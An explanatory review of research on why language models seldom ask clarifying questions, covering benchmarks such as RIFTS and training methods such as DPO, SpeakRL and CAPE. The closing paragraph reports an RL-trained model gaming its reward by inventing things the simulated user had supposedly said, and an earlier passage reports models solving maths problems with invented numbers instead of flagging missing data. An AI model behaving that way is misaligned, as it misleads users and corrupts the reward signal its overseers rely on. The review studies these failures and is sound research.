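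They do suggest a shortage of follow-ups. If users asked follow-ups equally often in both settings, the models' rate would be about a ninth of the human assistants'. Some of that gap probably comes from the tasks, since an assistant must know the day to book a train, while many requests to a chatbot need no further details. A model can also give more than the user asked for instead of asking a question. For example, if it cannot tell whether the user wants a story or a plan for one, it may supply both.

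Small differences in these rates mean little because the labels are unreliable. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own on 108 messages, and its average F1 score was 0.75. For clarifications it was 0.67, based on only seven examples.

The models in the logs acknowledged too much, while GPT-3.5 acknowledged too little in the counselling conversations. This is partly because the log study also counted an opening such as "I understand" before a long answer as an acknowledgement, and the counselling study did not.

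Misunderstandings tended to cluster. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn repaired or rephrased something rose from 12 per cent at the start of a conversation to 30 per cent after one such turn. Early failures may cause later ones, but the clustering could also arise because some requests are harder throughout. All the models in the logs were finished products, so we cannot tell from the study which stage of training shaped their behaviour.

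### The RIFTS benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real requests from WildChat, to test whether models ask questions when they should. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read a user's message and forecast the user's next move, without seeing the assistant's reply. They kept requests for which the forecast was both correct and especially confident, in four categories that determine what a model should do:

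| What the user is likely to do next | Example of a request | Response that scores a point |
|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | a name for a technical blog | follow-up question |
| Correct or rephrase | "I need to remove a heart" | clarifying question |
| Clarify | "What causes tailbone pain?" | clarifying question |
| None of these | converting one data type to another in code | neither |

Each model writes one reply, which GPT-4o-mini labels. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were right 23 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for choosing at random between a follow-up, a clarification and neither. The models were right 96 per cent of the time when the request needed no question, but 2 per cent of the time in the other three categories.

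This is almost exactly what a model that never asks would score: 24 per cent, because 139 of the 578 requests in the test set need no question. A model that always asked a clarifying question would score 50 per cent, because half the requests call for one. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of judgment, and the results for each category are more informative.

The remedy that Shaikh and colleagues tested has the same problem. They used the forecaster to decide when to instruct the model to clarify or follow up. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from about 24 to 54 per cent, only slightly more than it would get by always clarifying. The result still confirms that an instruction is enough to make a model ask questions, as it was for GPT-3.5 in the counselling conversations.

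Some requests in the first three categories also probably do not need a question. The forecaster was weak. Given one message that led to a particular kind of move and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Keeping only its best forecasts helps, but they still predict what users do after an answer, and a user who will have more to say later may not want a question first. Someone with tailbone pain may prefer to see a list of causes and then say which one fits.

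### Models from late 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published RIFTS scores for models from late 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the paper, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini from early 2025, scored 25 per cent. Other tests suggest that newer models differ in how they fail. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and let AI agents question a simulated user. An AI judge assessed the trials in which the agent asked at least one question. It found that GPT-5.2 asked for too much in 38 per cent of its trials, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent of theirs. Across all models, the rate of asking for too little rose from 26 to 48 per cent when the task failed.

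These agents had a dedicated tool for asking questions, which may have prompted them to ask, so the results may not apply to ordinary chat. But they do show that some models now ask questions in at least some settings.

Asking also does not guarantee a better answer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a large evaluation in which leading models tried to find out users' preferences before answering. In 29 per cent of attempts, the final answer suited the user less well than a generic one. In the basket-matching task, people who described the baskets to GPT-5.2 needed about six fewer turns in each successive round, but accuracy did not improve as it had when people worked with each other.

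### Losing track when a request arrives in pieces

A clarifying question helps only if the model can use the reply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by cutting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. One experiment used 31 instructions, each cut into two to eight pieces. With as few as two pieces, both models tested became much less reliable from one attempt to the next, though their best performance fell only a little.

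This gives models a reason to answer at once that people do not have. In the earlier example with two possible jobs, asking first was worth 0.9 to the user if the model always used the reply correctly, and guessing was worth 0.5. If the model used the reply correctly only 60 per cent of the time, asking would also be worth 0.5, which is 0.6 minus 0.1 for the user's effort. Rewarding the model for the outcome of the conversation would then give it no reason to ask until it became better at using replies.

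The paper acknowledges that real users do not give information in such small pieces. For most of the conversation, the simulated user also gives details the model has not requested, so the experiment tests how well a model combines information rather than how well it asks for it. The experiment also does not compare training stages.

### Other explanations for the lack of questions

Raters who judge one answer at a time may teach models not to ask, but there are several other possible causes.

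Pretraining is one possible explanation for models' tendency to answer directly. Shaikh and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because pretraining text contains many examples of instructions and responses. On this view, models already answer directly after pretraining, and later training fails to change this. But in the counselling experiments, the Llama base model used grounding acts as often as its SFT version, which complicates this explanation. A base model's behaviour may depend on the text it is continuing, so that it asks questions in a counselling session but gives direct answers in a page of homework solutions. Running RIFTS on the base, SFT and DPO checkpoints of one model would show which stage matters for ordinary requests.

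Another possible cause is a lack of questions in the SFT data. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made school maths problems unsolvable by deleting a sentence that contained a number. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct pointed out that information was missing in only 4.6 per cent of cases. A warning in the prompt raised this to 45.7 per cent, and SFT on an equal mix of complete and incomplete problems raised it to 64.6 per cent. SFT can therefore teach a model to stop and ask, but this does not prove that a lack of such examples caused the original behaviour. The large effect of the prompt suggests that the model already had some of the ability.

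Models may also fail to notice that anything is missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" without a year. Most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, but when told to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5 per cent of the time.

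Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect that a question is ambiguous but do not show it when answering. The models did label questions ambiguous more often than they signalled ambiguity in their answers, but this gap overstates their ability to detect it, because most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled 70 per cent of ambiguous questions and 55 per cent of clear ones as ambiguous would barely be able to tell them apart. If it asked for clarification whenever it applied the label, it would do so needlessly for more than half of the clear questions. The answering condition also told the models to answer, which would discourage clarifying questions.

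Transcripts from the maths problems are more direct evidence that models can notice missing information and answer anyway. Qiu and colleagues found that models often wrote something like "we need to know" in the first half of a response, then wrote "let us assume" and solved the problem with an invented number. In their early tests, more than 47 per cent of the text came after the first sign of doubt.

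Telling a model what is in the common ground does not fully solve the problem either. In the test of agents that act on a user's behalf, Chen and colleagues told the agents which of their proposals the user had accepted. The share of pairs in which the agent both acted and asked correctly rose from 9 to 34 per cent for a Qwen model and from 7 to 41 per cent for a DeepSeek model, but stayed near zero for a Gemini model. Failure to recognise what the user had accepted therefore explains only some of the errors.

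### Do users mind being asked?

Developers might also train models to answer at once because users want this. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how 180 people reacted to clarifying questions in everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two questions before receiving a recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation straight away. Each person made three decisions, and in two of them the recommendation broke a stated requirement, such as a budget.

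| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that it understood their needs (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only 17 per cent of those who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort. These results count against the idea that people simply dislike being asked. But two researchers had picked the best of three candidate questions on each point, and each question offered just two options. The recommendations also used the replies, so people may have liked the better fit rather than the questions. The participants were paid, so they may also have been more patient than someone in a hurry.

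The questions also made people less careful. Those who answered them accepted more faulty recommendations, especially when the fault concerned a topic the questions had covered (60 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for other topics). The recommendation always matched the preference the person had just expressed, which may have made the rest of that paragraph look safe.

This is a problem for training on user satisfaction. If developers asked people to rate whole conversations instead of single answers, the ratings would probably favour models that ask questions, but they might also favour questions that make a wrong answer more convincing. Rewarding correct final answers would avoid this, but it requires tasks with known answers.

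### Training on what happens after the question

If judging one answer at a time discourages questions, judging what follows should encourage useful ones. Zhang and colleagues did this for ambiguous factual questions by simulating several users who ask the same thing but want different answers:

1. The model proposes clarifying questions and direct answers.
2. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question according to the answer they want.
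3. The model gives a final answer to each user.
4. A response's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted, and ties go to the direct answer.

Suppose four users want four different answers. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 0.25. If a clarifying question leads to the right answer for three of them, it scores 0.75 and becomes the preferred response in a training pair. If all four want the same answer and the model can give it without asking, both responses score 1 and the direct answer is preferred. The method therefore rewards a clarifying question only when it leads to the right answer for more users than a direct answer would.

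Training on these labels raised F1 scores by 4 to 5 per cent compared with training on single-turn scores, and it improved the models' decisions about when to ask by about 3 per cent over existing methods. Of the training studies, this one comes closest to testing the proposed cause, because the researchers changed how they ranked the responses but kept the training method the same. It does not show that single-turn scores made deployed models stop asking, because the researchers started with base models and first fine-tuned them to ask. The users were also simulations with known answers, not human raters.

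CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this approach to general conversation, using simulated users and a reward that covers several turns. Bose and colleagues tested a version based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DPO on a task it had not been trained for, finding out how a user likes to have things explained. Its next question depended on the user's last reply in 28 to 44 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 29 per cent for the same Llama model with only a prompt. But its final answers suited users no better overall, because it asked generic questions about their background and how they liked to learn. Because CollabLLM starts from a finished chat model, it shows that developers can change how a model asks questions but doesn't explain why the original model seldom asked them.

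### Rewarding the question itself

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, reward the quality of a question instead of the outcome of the conversation. A model gets one reward for putting its reasoning and its question in the right format, and another from an AI judge that rates whether the question is relevant, clear and specific. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,000 synthetic conversations about bookings, with ambiguities added on purpose. They then measured how often it completed a booking for a simulated user:

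| Training | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| SFT | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model without this training, completed 44.1 per cent. Asking the right question early therefore made conversations shorter and more successful.

The DPO result is the most informative about the cause of the grounding gap. Each DPO pair contrasted a conversation in which the model asked and succeeded with one in which it did not ask and failed. DPO trained on these pairs did practically as well as SpeakRL, with a difference of 0.4 points that is far smaller than the variation between runs. In the counselling experiments, however, DPO on general preference data had made Mistral ask fewer follow-up questions. The DPO loss therefore does not in itself discourage questions, and the choice of pairs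 matters a great deal. This is consistent with the idea that single-answer ratings produce the wrong pairs, but does not prove it, because the researchers built their pairs to favour asking.

The success rates may also overstate how well the method would work elsewhere. The training conversations came from the same dataset as the test tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, judged the questions and played the user. The reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that a model could learn to ask too many.

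Qiu and colleagues rewarded models for both asking and the outcome. On an incomplete maths problem, the model earns a reward for stopping to ask, which halves with each turn of delay, and another for solving the problem once it has the missing sentence. On a complete problem, it is penalised for asking. After this training, the smaller Qwen2.5 model solved 62 per cent of the incomplete problems, compared with 32 per cent after SFT on the same data. The 3-billion-parameter version solved 74 per cent, compared with 63 per cent after SFT, even though SFT had made it slightly better at noticing gaps (90 per cent, compared with 88). The outcome reward thus seems to have improved how the model used the new information. The training did not teach the model to phrase a good question, because it only had to write "insufficient information" and the software supplied the missing sentence.

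Training can also reduce the number of questions a model asks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions about software tasks, rewarding those that were relevant and that the user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37 per cent while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more questions often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

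Most of these studies rely on simulated users, but *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested its trained assistant with people. The results came closer to what the task required, and the assistant used about 2,700 tokens per round instead of 5,600 because its hidden reasoning was shorter, although its visible output grew slightly. Like the other systems that start from chat models, this assistant is evidence that developers can teach a model to ask well, but not that preference training had taught the model to do otherwise.

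### The same questions for everyone

Rewarding the outcome does not always produce questions that fit the user. Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to ask a simulated user five questions about their preferences before another model wrote the answer. The reward came at the end and depended on how well an AI judge thought the answer matched those preferences.

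On one medical problem, the model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and avoiding errors. None of these questions concerned anything the users cared about. Each user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference, but the model did not change its approach. This model would score very well on the rate measure of grounding because it asked questions in every conversation.

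Here, narrow output and poor grounding are the same failure. The model's questions hardly depend on what each user has written, so they have low across-input diversity, a form of mode collapse, and fail to establish what the user wants. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which comes late and doesn't show which of the five questions helped. Training can then converge on a fixed list of questions that works tolerably for the average user, because that list scores well enough.

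As an alternative, they built CAPE, which learns from many users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. For example, if someone rejects a chatty tone, CAPE infers that they may want formal definitions and asks about that next. In the table, the number before the slash is how often a different reply led to a different next question. The number after it is how well the final answer suited the user, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences.

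| Method | Medicine | Competition maths | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 17% / 22 | 29% / 29 | 29% / 31 | 22% / 18 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21% / 71 | 0% / 76 | 28% / 71 | 22% / 55 |
| No questions, assume average preferences | – / 73 | – / 74 | – / 82 | – / 72 |
| CAPE | 49% / 77 | 39% / 80 | 62% / 87 | 43% / 78 |

Reinforcement learning clearly made the questions more uniform only in maths, where every user received the same list. In the other three subjects, the model was already about as unresponsive with prompting alone. Training greatly improved the final answers, but in three of the four subjects they suited users no better than answers based on average preferences, given without asking any questions.

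The reward came from an AI judge that had each simulated user's profile, so human raters' preference for familiar or complete answers played no part. The uniform questions are therefore not evidence against preference training in particular, but they do show that a reward for the whole conversation can still produce a model that does not adapt to what the user says.

CAPE's advantage also comes more from drawing better conclusions from the replies than from choosing better questions. It needed six random questions to do as well as it did with five chosen ones. It could also learn directly from a label for every preference, while the reinforcement learning model had to learn from a single score at the end.

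The simulated users in these tests gave only minimal replies. When Bose and colleagues made them more talkative, the model trained by reinforcement learning cheated by inventing things the user had supposedly told it earlier, and the simulated user responded as if they were true.
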